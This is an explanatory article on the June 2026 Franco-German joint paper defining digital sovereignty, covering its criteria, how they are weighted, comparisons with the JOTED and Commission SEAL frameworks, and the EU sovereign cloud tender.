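# The Franco-German definition and criteria of digital sovereignty (June 2026)

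## What Germany and France published, and why

The Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty, a six-page policy document by the governments of Germany and France, defines digital sovereignty roughly as the ability of a state, an administration or a company to use and control digital technology without depending on someone who could withhold or abuse it. Digital ministers Karsten Wildberger of Germany and Anne Le Hénanff of France presented it on 17 June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The paper groups its criteria under six dimensions, which range from the ownership of suppliers to the energy supply of data centres. It has no legal force. The two governments wrote it to influence laws that the European Union (EU) was about to negotiate, above all a cloud law that the European Commission had proposed two weeks earlier.

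Wildberger heads the German ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (BMDS). In its press release for the day, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026), he called reducing technological dependence "das geopolitische Gebot der Stunde" (the geopolitical imperative of the hour). He wanted as many member states as possible to support the definition, and he wanted to write the subject into coming EU legislation. Le Hénanff spoke of months of intensive dialogue since a summit in Berlin, and of support for the Commission's own work. On stage at VivaTech, Wildberger added that he was not calling for protectionism. Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, quotes him describing sovereignty as "openness from a position of strength". He could point to a recent example, since the United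 States had suspended foreigners' access to the latest AI models of the American company Anthropic the week before.

### Europe's dependence on foreign clouds

Much of the argument concerns cloud computing. A company or public office that uses the cloud rents computing power, storage and software in a provider's data centres and reaches them over the internet, instead of running its own machines. The customer saves the cost of buying and maintaining hardware and can add capacity within minutes, but the provider controls the machines, administrator access and prices.

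The largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. All three have their headquarters in the United States, which makes them "third-country" (non-EU) companies in EU terminology. Much of their appeal comes from the hundreds of ready-made services they sell on top of computing power, such as databases, translation and fraud detection.

Lock-in also begins with those services. A customer that has built its software around one provider's database can leave only by rewriting programs, moving data and retraining staff. If that takes too much time or money, the customer stays, even on worse terms. David Amiel, the French minister for public accounts, told a parliamentary inquiry on 20 May 2026 that Ugap, a central purchasing body for the French public sector, would stop selling Oracle software under its dedicated contract. It would go on renewing existing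 licences, he said, because some of the migrations are very demanding (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). Suppliers can also make it harder to leave. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025), the record of a committee meeting, Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the German digital ministry, complained that a large American company was converting its server products almost overnight so that every path led into a single cloud.

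Amiel told the inquiry to watch for three risks: extraterritorial laws, a "kill switch" and sudden price rises. An extraterritorial law lets a state compel a company to act, or hand over data, outside that state's territory. An American provider that stores a German hospital's records in Frankfurt, for example, is still subject to American courts. The kill switch means the abrupt interruption of a service, whether the provider decides on it or a government orders it. Accidents can do the same damage on a smaller scale. The American internet company Cloudflare had an outage on the day of the Berlin summit in November 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron used it as an argument there. Sudden price rises are a risk because a supplier can charge more when it knows that the customer cannot leave.

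Amiel also cautioned that a supplier may be reassuring on one of these counts and less so on another. For example, a European firm that runs American software in its own data centres may offer good protection against foreign court orders but still have to pay whatever licence fee the American vendor sets.

The urgency comes from European providers' loss of market share. The European Commission's proposed cloud law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), opens with the figures. EU providers held 29% of the EU cloud market in 2017 and 15% in 2022, and their share has stagnated since. Three hyperscalers from outside the EU now control over 70% of the market. European providers grew far more slowly than their competitors, though their sales did not necessarily fall, because the market grew strongly in the meantime. The Data Act, an existing EU law, already obliges cloud providers to make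 switching easier. The Commission judges that this helps customers leave but does little to create European providers they could switch to.

Other figures are less certain. A study by the consultancy Asterès produced the widely quoted estimate that Europe spends €264 billion a year on foreign business software and cloud services. The study was commissioned by Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy IT. Amiel reported that 90% of the French state's spending on office IT goes to suppliers from outside Europe, above all Microsoft, but that 54% of the software the state and local authorities ordered through Ugap in 2025 came from French or European publishers. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, disputed the 54% figure, saying that Asterès had counted the American software company VMware as European because it had a registered office in Ireland.

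Her objection shows why two governments would spend months on a definition. Until it is settled what counts as European, a minister can report that most purchases are European and a member of parliament can dispute it using the same invoices. France has long asked for a European preference, a rule that would give European suppliers an advantage in strategic sectors such as cloud and AI. At the same hearing, Le Hénanff argued that France cannot have such a preference without knowing exactly what it refers to.

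### From Toulon to the task force

The joint paper goes back to the Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular meeting of the two cabinets, held in Toulon on 29 August 2025. Earlier that week, US President Donald Trump had threatened countries that regulate and tax digital services with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron rejected the threats together, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Macron also conceded that "we are dependent when it comes to cloud technologies".

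The two cabinets adopted a list of joint projects, which appears in German in the Bundesregierung's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025). Four of the 27 flagship projects fell under digital sovereignty, but none of them was a common definition. The four were a summit in Berlin, cooperation on cloud sovereignty (with talks on extraterritorial laws), wider use of sovereign office software in public administration, and joint positions on EU digital rules.

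A joint definition would have been hard to write in the summer of 2025. In late October, around a meeting of EU heads of government, *Berlin and Paris* (Pascarella, 2025) still described the two countries as divided, with Paris in favour of a centralised approach and Berlin open to the market. When a member of the Bundestag put this to Jarzombek a few days before the summit, he did not deny it. He answered that France leans towards industrial policy and Germany towards a more market-liberal understanding, that neither is alone in Europe with its view, and that the art lies in using both. The difference affects any list of criteria, because a government that trusts the market will tend to ask whether a service meets certain requirements, whoever owns it, while a government with an industrial policy will also want to know who owns the provider and where the jobs are.

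More than 900 people attended the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025) reports that ministers from 23 member states took part and that companies pledged over €12 billion in investment. Merz promised that the German state would become an "anchor customer" for European digital products, a large and dependable buyer whose orders allow a young supplier to grow. Merz and Macron differed in tone. According to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*, Merz sought sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude anyone who follows the rules, though he did not reject "Buy European" clauses. Macron held that buyers should choose a European solution wherever one exists.

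At the summit, France and Germany set up the task force that would write the joint paper. According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, its job was to define what constitutes a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty, and shape policy tools for sectors such as cloud, AI and cybersecurity. When France and Germany reported on the summit to the other governments two weeks later, in the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they mentioned the task force in half a sentence and described it more broadly, as a joint task force "on European Digital Sovereignty". All EU member states also signed a declaration on digital sovereignty in Berlin on the day of the summit, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). That declaration is unrelated to the joint paper,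 though neither has legal force. It grew out of an initiative raised in the Council the previous June.

Business customers had also asked for a definition. Four associations of corporate IT users, Beltug from Belgium, Cigref from France, CIO Platform Nederland and the German VOICE, addressed a statement to the summit, Agence Europe's *Joint Declaration on Digital Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty*. It ended by calling on France, Germany, the other member states, the Commission and the European Parliament to agree on a shared definition of digital sovereignty. Separate national definitions could mean different sets of requirements for a company with offices in several member states. But Stéfane Fermigier, co-president of CNLL, an association that represents French open-source software companies, reports that Cigref regards the joint paper's doctrine as irrelevant to its members because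 it believes sovereignty belongs to the state alone. His commentary, *Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (Fermigier, 2026), was published on the day of the launch.

Only government officials drafted the text. They came from the BMDS, the German Chancellery and the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the department of the French economy ministry that deals with business policy. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique*, Paris and Berlin had not previously had a common view of digital sovereignty, and the text accommodates the sensitivities of both. The magazine considers the passages on cooperation with trusted international partners an important concession to Germany, which had recently agreed with Amazon's cloud division on a €7.8 billion cloud on German soil, separate from the rest of Amazon's infrastructure.

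### Announced: a "European digital service"

Until shortly before VivaTech, the French government was promising something narrower than what it and Germany published. Le Hénanff told the parliamentary inquiry in May that the Berlin summit had decided on a Franco-German definition of the "European digital service", and that she hoped to present it at the fair. Three weeks later, Newman (2026) still used that name in *France, Germany set to unveil joint 'European digital service' criteria*.

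The ministers then presented a definition of digital sovereignty, which the joint paper describes as a capability that a state or a company can have to a greater or lesser degree. Several of the criteria describe things that no cloud provider could deliver, such as the digital literacy of citizens or Europe's access to satellites. The phrase "European digital service" does not occur in the text. A definition of that term would sort products into European and non-European, so a public buyer could favour the European ones and a losing bidder could ask a court to check the decision.

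The joint paper keeps the criteria that France had proposed, but in a softer form. At the hearing, Le Hénanff had named the company's headquarters, the number of people it employs in Europe and the European share of value added, and said it remained to be seen whether these criteria would survive. The paper includes a criterion on the seat of the top-holding company, the company at the head of a provider's ownership chain, but companies from trusted partner states can also qualify under certain conditions. The location of staff "may" serve as an indicator. The two governments want to measure the share of value added within the EU but set no minimum percentage. The place where data is hosted, which Le Hénanff had mentioned earlier in the same hearing, did not become a separate criterion.

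German reluctance to judge services by origin probably accounts for part of this. eco (2026), the association of the German internet industry, shares that reluctance. It welcomed the criteria on the day they were published, but in the same statement warned against blanket rules on country of origin. Buyers cannot yet learn from the joint paper which products qualify. Compiling a catalogue of sovereign solutions is among the first tasks of the Franco-German Forum for the Future, a platform for companies and officials that the ministers relaunched on the day the criteria were published.

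### Legal status and the way into EU law

In the text that BMDS published, the two governments call their paper "legally non-binding" and "of a political nature". They rule out any obligation on member states to invest and any additional public spending. They also say they do not intend to impose conditions on what private companies buy, although companies may voluntarily use the criteria to examine their own dependencies. Public authorities that apply the criteria when spending money must still follow the ordinary budget rules, including cost efficiency. The paper does not require any authority to reject a bid, and it gives suppliers no basis for legal action.

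Fermigier hopes that ministries that have signed a list of criteria will feel politically bound to follow it in their own purchasing. But the paper is aimed mainly at the European Commission and the other member states. The two governments describe it as a contribution to the Commission's work on its Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026, which includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA).

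An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it and submits it to the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, and to the European Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens. Each decides what changes it wants. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission, in talks known as trilogues, to agree on a common text, which becomes law only if Parliament and Council both approve it. Approval in the Council normally takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France have the two largest populations in the EU, about a third of the total between them, but they still need a good number of allies for any criterion they want in the law.

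This is why the date of publication drew criticism. Fermigier points out that the paper came seven months after the Berlin summit, although much of its substance had been public since the autumn of 2025, and two weeks after the Commission had adopted its package. He writes that the Commission retreated on three significant points between a draft that circulated in late May and the final version, under pressure from American technology companies and diplomats, and that a joint Franco-German position could have had some influence at that stage. Fermigier is an interested party, since one of the earlier frameworks was his own. It is impossible to know whether the two governments could have prevented those retreats, but he has a point about the procedure. The Commission alone decides what goes into a proposal, so before 3 June a joint letter from Berlin and Paris might have been enough to change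 a paragraph. Since then, any change has needed a majority in the Council and the agreement of Parliament. Fermigier still expects the paper to have its most tangible effect in the trilogue on CADA, if the two governments defend their criteria there.

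## What the definition says and leaves out

The definition is one sentence halfway through the joint paper. In the English text that BMDS published, the two governments describe a "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control" digital technology and hardware independently and securely, so that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation can act independently and have the final say over its own processes and activities.

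### The definition phrase by phrase

"Capability" and "capacity" are near-synonyms, and the two governments do not explain why they use both. In the bilingual version, France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the French definition has only "capacité", but a paragraph later the same English pair appears in French as "la capacité et les moyens", the ability and the means. If that is the distinction, a city whose engineers know how to move its email to another provider, but which cannot spare the staff to move 20,000 accounts, has the capability but lacks the capacity. Since the two language versions differ, the distinction can't matter much.

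The five verbs range from developing a technology to controlling it, and few organisations need to do all five. A district court does not need to develop a database, but it has to use one, adapt it when procedural law changes, and control who reads the files. With a closed product from abroad, the court can adapt the database and control access only as far as the vendor allows. "Develop" and "provide" concern suppliers, so the definition covers supply as well as use. A customer who can switch freely between three American clouds is fairly independent, but Europe would not be developing or providing any of them.

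Hardware makes the definition very hard to meet. A European cloud company that runs open-source software in its own data centre will usually still depend on processors from American designers and Asian factories. *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a policy brief by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, calls complete self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic. Under a strict reading of the definition, therefore, almost nobody in Europe is digitally sovereign. The ministers soften this in their next sentence by asking that sovereignty match the "specific risk constellation" of each use.

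The phrase "independent, self-determined and secure" probably comes from the German side. Gabriele Goldacker's *Digitale Souveränität* (2017), a paper for the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defined digital sovereignty as the sum of abilities and opportunities that let individuals and institutions play their roles in the digital world "selbstständig, selbstbestimmt und sicher", the same three adjectives in the same order. Goldacker also held that digital sovereignty comes in degrees, as the two governments do. But her definition names individuals first, while the Franco-German list of holders omits them.

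An organization can outsource and still keep "final decision-making authority" (in French, "pouvoir ultime de décision"). A hospital can store its patient records with a cloud provider and keep that authority, as long as it still decides who gets access, when the software changes and when the contract ends. It loses the authority if the provider can force it onto a new product, or if a foreign court can order the provider to release the files.

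Two further sentences add that sovereign solutions should be technologically and economically competitive, and that requirements should rest on international benchmarks and "pursue a leadership ambition". Here the two governments express a wish for quality in addition to independence, since an office with a slow but wholly European word processor would already be independent.

The two governments also do not set out how to tell a critical dependency from an ordinary one, although sovereignty is supposed to reduce critical dependencies. They have left that question to the Franco-German Forum for the Future, where one of the first tasks, according to BMDS, is a common framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies.

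### Defensive and proactive aims

The two governments distinguish defensive from proactive aims. The defensive aims are to protect against external coercion, "whether through legal means or technological restrictions", and to safeguard strategic assets and sensitive data. The proactive aims are to build European capability through education, research, innovation and stronger European value chains. For example, a ministry acts defensively when it encrypts its files and keeps the keys to itself, and proactively when it orders software from a young European company to help that company grow.

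A purchase can serve one aim without serving the other. Suppose a German authority runs American office software in a German-owned data centre, cut off from the vendor's network. This gives it some protection against a foreign court order or a sudden switch-off, but the licence fees still go to the United States and European developers gain nothing. If the authority instead buys from a European start-up that rents its servers from Amazon, the money builds European expertise but the data stay exposed. The two governments call the aims complementary and give a general rule that strengths in one dimension can offset deficits in another, but they do not say which aim comes first when a budget covers only one.

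The ministers also say that more sovereignty "does not mean turning towards protectionism and isolationism". They want to keep cooperating with trusted international partners, above all those that respect human rights, democratic principles, the rule of law and basic standards of data protection. Obligations under trade agreements stay in force. Partners must also "meet our requirements for digital sovereignty", but the ministers do not name any country that does. One reason for this openness is that they want European companies and governments to keep access to state-of-the-art technology.

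France and Germany had been particular about the word "open" before. The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which all member states signed that November, calls for strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty "in an open manner". France and Germany had a footnote added that instead calls for strengthening sovereignty and an "open digital ecosystem". "In an open manner" restricts every measure a government takes for the sake of sovereignty, whereas the footnote makes an open ecosystem a second goal alongside sovereignty.

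### What the two governments exclude

The joint paper opens by setting aside defence and national security. The two governments refer to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states and, in its third sentence, leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each state. That sentence mentions only national security, but Berlin and Paris apply it to defence as well. The criteria therefore do not cover military networks or the systems of the intelligence services. A defence ministry can rent an American cloud for its troops without contradicting the joint paper, although a shutdown from abroad might do more harm there than anywhere else. The criteria still refer to NATO standards and to key technologies of the defence industry.

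Ruling out conditions on private purchasing removes any pressure on most of the market, because a company such as a bank or a carmaker can still buy whatever it chooses. Fermigier, of the open-source association CNLL, notes that the private sector accounts for the largest share of digital activity in France and Germany.

The two governments refuse to create any duty to invest or spend, which weakens mainly the proactive aims. An authority can often write an exit plan or an encryption requirement into its next contract at modest cost, but research programmes and data centres need new money. The governments acknowledge this under the economic dimension, writing that a European ecosystem "also requires strategic state investment", but they do not commit to providing it.

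### The six dimensions and the JOTED framework

The criteria fall under six dimensions in three categories. Fermigier says the six largely follow JOTED, a framework he proposed in September 2025. The acronym stands for its five dimensions: jurisdictional, operational, technical, economic and data sovereignty. The EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) sets them out in full. The initiative is a group of volunteers, many from the technology industry, who campaign for European digital infrastructure. The table matches the six dimensions with JOTED's five.

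| Category | Dimension in the joint paper | What it covers | Closest JOTED dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Capability to implement and enforce | Power to insist on EU law and on one's own conditions, including who owns the provider | Jurisdiction and governance |
| Foundational | Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | Research, skills, finance for start-ups, work on standards | None |
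| Economic | Economic value creation | Value added, skilled jobs and development work in the EU | Economic |
| Technical and systemic | Protection of data | Safeguards for the most sensitive data | Data |
| Technical and systemic | Substitutability and interoperability | Changing provider or technology within reasonable time and cost | Technical |
| Technical and systemic | Infrastructure resilience | Data centres, components, energy, networks, satellites | Operational, in part |

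JOTED and the joint paper do overlap in subject matter, but the joint paper adds the capability to design, deploy and use technologies, including research funding and venture capital. JOTED has only traces of this, such as a requirement that most of a provider's research and development for its core technology take place in Europe. Fermigier instead considers substitutability the new dimension, split off from JOTED's technical one, but JOTED's technical dimension is already almost entirely about substitutability. It covers open standards, portable data, inspectable source code and a binding exit plan. The joint paper keeps only fragments of JOTED's operational dimension. The EuroStack Industry Initiative wants every administrator with privileged access to live and work in Europe and have a European employer, whereas the joint paper treats the location of employees and the "place of operational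 control" as possible indicators of skilled employment.

The two texts also work differently. JOTED is a test for providers that begins with entry conditions. Every company in the ownership chain must have its seat in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association. Europeans must hold most of the voting rights, and no outsider may have a blocking minority. A bidder that fails these conditions is excluded, however good its encryption. Those that pass must reach minimum levels of technical, operational and data sovereignty, which the buyer sets according to the sensitivity of the contract. The economic dimension then helps the buyer choose among the qualified bidders. Microsoft would fail the entry conditions. Whether it would qualify under the joint paper is uncertain, because no dimension there is an entry condition and companies from trusted partner states can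 qualify under certain conditions. EuroStack wants to abandon the label "trusted provider" as misleading marketing. However, JOTED is more lenient towards Swiss and Norwegian parent companies, which satisfy its rule on seats outright but would have to count as coming from a trusted partner state under the joint paper.

Fermigier's claim is therefore right about the list of topics but not about the method. The similarity also does not prove borrowing. By his own account, other frameworks, including one from the Commission, were under discussion by the autumn of 2025, and anyone who lists the risks of foreign clouds will include ownership, data and lock-in.

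### Who can be sovereign

The JRC, the Commission's research service, defines the term more narrowly, as the EU's capacity "to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while it stays open and connected to global networks. The EU is the only holder of sovereignty in this definition. The JRC's brief divides the subject into four layers: governance, infrastructure (with software and data), products and markets, and people. The people layer covers rights, skills and trust, because the JRC argues that sovereignty risks remaining a top-down project without digitally literate citizens. In the joint paper, citizens' digital literacy is a single criterion under the economic dimension. The JRC's definition is of little use to a purchasing officer because it contains nothing to check a service against. It is easier to use as a description of what the EU wants, and it has stayed in use.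 CADA does not define digital sovereignty, and *Cloud and AI development act* (Tristan Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing last updated on 18 November 2026, five months after the joint paper, uses the JRC's definition to explain the term.

The member states' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, November 2025), an Austrian initiative, is broader than the Franco-German definition. Under the declaration, digital sovereignty includes the ability of "individuals, businesses and institutions" to act independently in the digital world. France and Germany signed it, but seven months later their own list of who holds digital sovereignty omits individuals, and they do not explain why. Someone who cannot move photos and contacts from one phone system to another has a sovereignty problem under the declaration, but not under the Franco-German definition.

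Cigref, the French IT buyers' association, objects to extending sovereignty beyond the state. In *Europe : la souveraineté numérique au défi de l'autonomie technologique*, its managing director Henri d'Agrain (2023) complained that people use the word "à tort et à travers" (indiscriminately). Under oath before the French parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026, he said that sovereignty belongs exclusively to the state, which has sole authority over a population and a territory, limited only by international commitments it has freely accepted. He saw no reason to define the word differently in digital matters and attributed talk of a "sovereign cloud" to intellectual laziness (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). For companies, he uses the term resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them.

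Cigref has not always been so strict. In a joint declaration that Agence Europe published in November 2025, Cigref and its Belgian, Dutch and German counterparts attributed sovereignty to "states and supranational organisations", which includes the EU. They also used "The Sovereign Cloud" in a section heading. The objection still has some force, because if a product can be sovereign, vendors can use the word in their marketing.

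The choice of word decides who has to act. Cigref thinks each company should map its own dependencies and judge the risks for its sector and locations. D'Agrain told the inquiry that most large organisations now have strategies to keep their most sensitive data on their own machines and knowingly use the big international providers for the rest. Cigref holds governments and the EU responsible for building a European industry, through regulation, investment, public purchasing and competition law. His main example was VMware, whose software every Cigref member used in 2022. In September 2021, Cigref had complained to the French competition authority about how the American company Broadcom treated customers after earlier takeovers, but he said the authority never investigated. In 2022 Cigref warned the Commission and the French authorities that the same would happen if Broadcom bought VMware.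 Broadcom did buy it, and customers faced massive price increases in 2024 and 2025, which was the state's failure rather than theirs if sovereignty is a matter for the state.

Fermigier and the two governments count organisations among the holders of digital sovereignty, so a company's purchases, software architecture and choice of research sites all bear on it. Fermigier argues that if organisations were left out, nobody would be responsible for several of its dimensions. He adds that companies like Cigref's members pay most of the €264 billion that Cigref estimates Europe spends on American software and cloud services.

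In day-to-day risk management the two views largely agree, because a careful company will want an exit plan whether it calls the goal resilience or sovereignty. They differ on the economic criteria. Suppose an insurer can choose between an American cloud and a more expensive European one, with a tested exit plan for both. If its own risk analysis shows no difference, it will choose the American one. The criterion on value added in the EU favours the European one, but the insurer would pay the extra and the benefit would go mostly to European developers. The joint paper does not oblige the insurer to buy the European service. In their declaration, Cigref and its partner associations ask for tax measures and other incentives to encourage private companies to buy European, which fits their view of who is responsible.

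## How the criteria are weighed against each other

The two governments explain how to combine the six dimensions in a short passage headed "Application logic". In the text that BMDS published, they call their framework "modular and scalable". Dimensions can carry different weights, strengths in several dimensions can add up, and a strength in one can, "depending on the context", compensate for a deficit in another. For example, a cloud provider with a foreign parent company might compensate with excellent encryption or a large research centre in Grenoble.

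The governments also want requirements to rise with risk, so that sovereignty counts for more "in critical environments". They want buyers to make this distinction for each group of products or services and, where necessary, for single components. A hospital, for example, could set strict requirements for its patient database and minimal ones for the program that prints the canteen menu, even if both run in the same cloud.

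Nobody can calculate a result from the criteria, because the governments set no weights, no scale for scoring a service and no threshold below which a service fails. They also do not say which uses count as critical, or whether the buyer, a national agency or a European body should do the assessment. The rule about risk can be read in two ways, and the choice between them can decide who wins the contract. For a critical use, a buyer could give some dimensions more weight in an average, or set a minimum level in those dimensions and reject every service that falls short.

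### Two invented cloud services

Suppose a public buyer scores two cloud services on each of the six dimensions, from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). All numbers in this example are invented. Service A belongs to a non-EU company that employs thousands of engineers in Europe, funds research there, runs robust data centres and uses open interfaces. However, its parent company must obey foreign court orders. Service B comes from a European provider that is solid in every respect but not outstanding in any.

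The second dimension in the table stands for the research and training the provider carries out in the EU, because no cloud service has a "scientific ecosystem" of its own.

| Dimension | Service A | Service B | Equal weights | Weights for a critical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to implement and enforce | 1 | 3 | 16.7% | 30% |
| Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | 4 | 3 | 16.7% | 5% |
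| Economic value creation | 4 | 3 | 16.7% | 5% |
| Protection of data | 2 | 3 | 16.7% | 30% |
| Substitutability and interoperability | 4 | 3 | 16.7% | 15% |
| Infrastructure resilience | 4 | 3 | 16.7% | 15% |

To get a weighted average, the buyer multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With a minimum level, a single score below it is enough to exclude the service.

| Method | Service A | Service B | Winner |
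|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 3.17 | 3.00 | A |
| Equal weights, but at least 2 in every dimension | excluded | 3.00 | B |
| Average with the weights for a critical use | 2.50 | 3.00 | B |

Service B scores 3.00 under any weights, because all its scores are the same. Service A would have 4.00 if it were perfect. It loses three points times the weight of enforcement and two points times the weight of data protection:

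Score of A = 4 − (3 × weight of enforcement) − (2 × weight of data protection)

The ranking reverses when the two deductions add up to more than 1. If the two dimensions have the same weight, this happens at 20% each, compared with 16.7% each when all dimensions are weighted equally. A buyer can therefore make the preferred service rank first by changing two weights by a few percentage points, and the losing bidder could not use the joint paper to show that the weights were wrong.

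The division into six dimensions also affects the result, because some criteria appear under two of them. The two governments list a European scientific ecosystem that can lead in key technologies under both skills and economic value, in nearly the same words, so Service A gains points twice for its research. Foreign extraterritorial laws appear under both enforcement and data protection, so Service A loses points twice because of its parent company.

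Heavier weights for critical uses do not give the same protection as a minimum level. Suppose Service A lets customers hold the only encryption keys, which raises its data protection score from 2 to 4. With the weights for a critical use, its overall score reaches 3.10 and it overtakes Service B again, although its parent company still answers to a foreign court and its enforcement score is still 1. A minimum of 2 in every dimension would still exclude it.

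Whether exclusion would be sensible here is debatable. If the service only stores files, encryption reduces the harm of a foreign court order because the provider can hand over only unreadable data. A strength in one dimension then offsets a weakness in another, though encryption would not help if the parent company had to switch the service off. The research centre in Grenoble may be good for Europe, but it does not stop a court in Virginia from obtaining the files. The two governments do not distinguish between strengths that reduce the harm from a weakness and strengths that are separate benefits, and an average treats them alike.

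### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) already contained a numerical scheme. The Commission's department for digital services wrote the six-page document for a single purchase of cloud services for the EU's own institutions. *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, notes that the German Federal Office for Information Security has since built its own cloud criteria on the framework.

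The Commission divides sovereignty into eight objectives and grades a service on each, using Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEAL). At SEAL-0, non-EU companies have exclusive control of the service and only foreign law governs it. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends materially on non-EU companies, which control it indirectly. At SEAL-3, non-EU companies have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control and no critical non-EU dependencies.

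Bidders fill in a questionnaire, and each answer earns a number of points and corresponds to a SEAL. The buyer sets a minimum SEAL for each objective in the tender specifications, and begins by excluding every bid that misses any of these minimums. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026) defines a service's overall SEAL as the lowest it reaches on any objective. By that rule, the invented Service A's overall SEAL would be 1 and Service B's would be 3.

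The buyer uses the points only to compare the remaining bidders. For each objective, the buyer divides the bidder's points by the maximum and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. The Sovereignty Score is the sum of these results. For example, the supply chain objective has a weight of 20%, so a bidder with half the available points for it gets 10 out of a possible 20 percentage points. The table lists the weights and the main requirements of SEAL-2, the minimum the Commission chose for its own tender.

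| Objective | Weight | Main requirements at SEAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | The service keeps running if the foreign vendor cuts it off, but gets no more updates or security patches |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Separate legal entities; limited exposure to foreign export controls |
| Data and AI | 10% | Full control of the data, including encryption, location and deletion |
| Operational | 15% | Local operation; experts from outside the EU may still be necessary |
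| Supply chain | 20% | Documentation for most of the supply chain; critical suppliers open to audit |
| Technology | 15% | Partial interoperability |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Local security operations, immediate reporting, audits allowed |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | A documented and transparent approach |

The low weight for legal independence drew ridicule. PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* quotes the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand, who called the framework "beyond parody", and warns that an American company under American surveillance law could outscore a European one. This is arithmetically correct, since a bidder with no points for legal independence and full marks elsewhere would score 90%. However, such a bidder would be excluded before scoring if the buyer had set a serious minimum for the legal objective. The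 Commission defends the 10% weight similarly, saying that the procedure already contains significant safeguards on legal matters and security.

The weights matter even less once price is counted. In the Commission's tender, quality made up 70% of the final mark and price 30%, according to the official award notice, the Publications Office of the EU's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (2026). The Sovereignty Score was one component of quality. Even if it had been the only one, legal independence would have decided at most 7 of 100 points, less than a quarter of the 30 for price. In practice, then, a buyer has to rely almost entirely on the minimum level to exclude services that a foreign state can reach.

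### The tender and its winners

The Commission opened the tender on 10 October 2025. It wanted up to four providers for six years and expected to choose them by February 2026, as it wrote in *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty with a EUR 180 million tender* (2025). The contracts together can be worth at most €180 million.

The result came in April. Three of the four winners reached SEAL-3: the Luxembourg company Post Telecom with its French partners OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, the German provider STACKIT, and Scaleway from France. All three develop their own technology. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 and uses services from S3NS, a joint venture of the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. In *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), the Commission concluded that even non-European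 technology can meet the minimum if European companies operate it within a strict framework.

The Commission also found that SEAL-4 is useless for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. Its guidance suggests relaxing that level, at least temporarily, so that SEAL-4 can separate providers exposed to a hostile takeover from those that are not. The Commission also found it laborious to check what bidders said about themselves. The questionnaire had 43 questions, and bidders had to answer 19 of them again for every technical layer of their service, such as storage, networks and identity management.

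### Sovereignty washing

Fermigier of CNLL objects to compensation as such. He lists it among the "portes ouvertes au sovereignty washing" (open doors to sovereignty washing), by which critics mean presenting a service as sovereign when a foreign company or state controls it. In his commentary on the joint paper, he says the rule is exactly the mechanism that lets some services pass as sovereign, such as S3NS or Bleu, a French cloud built on Microsoft technology, because they could offset their legal dependence with a good score for European economic value.

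Fermigier objects to how the joint paper uses the scores once the criteria have been assessed. He does not object to lists of criteria that resemble his own. In *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (2025), he found a "striking convergence" between the detailed criteria in the Commission's scheme and those in JOTED.

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, had criticized the Commission's use of averages eight months earlier. *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) compares sovereignty to organic food, which either qualifies for the label or does not. It objects that the Commission's score "averages the impossible with the irrelevant", meaning that it combines full EU control over every hardware component with participation in EU schemes. CISPE expected most European providers to score lower than the hyperscalers. The Commission's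 choice of winners does not support that expectation, as three of them run on European technology. However, its announcement gives no scores, so it is impossible to say where a hyperscaler would have ranked.

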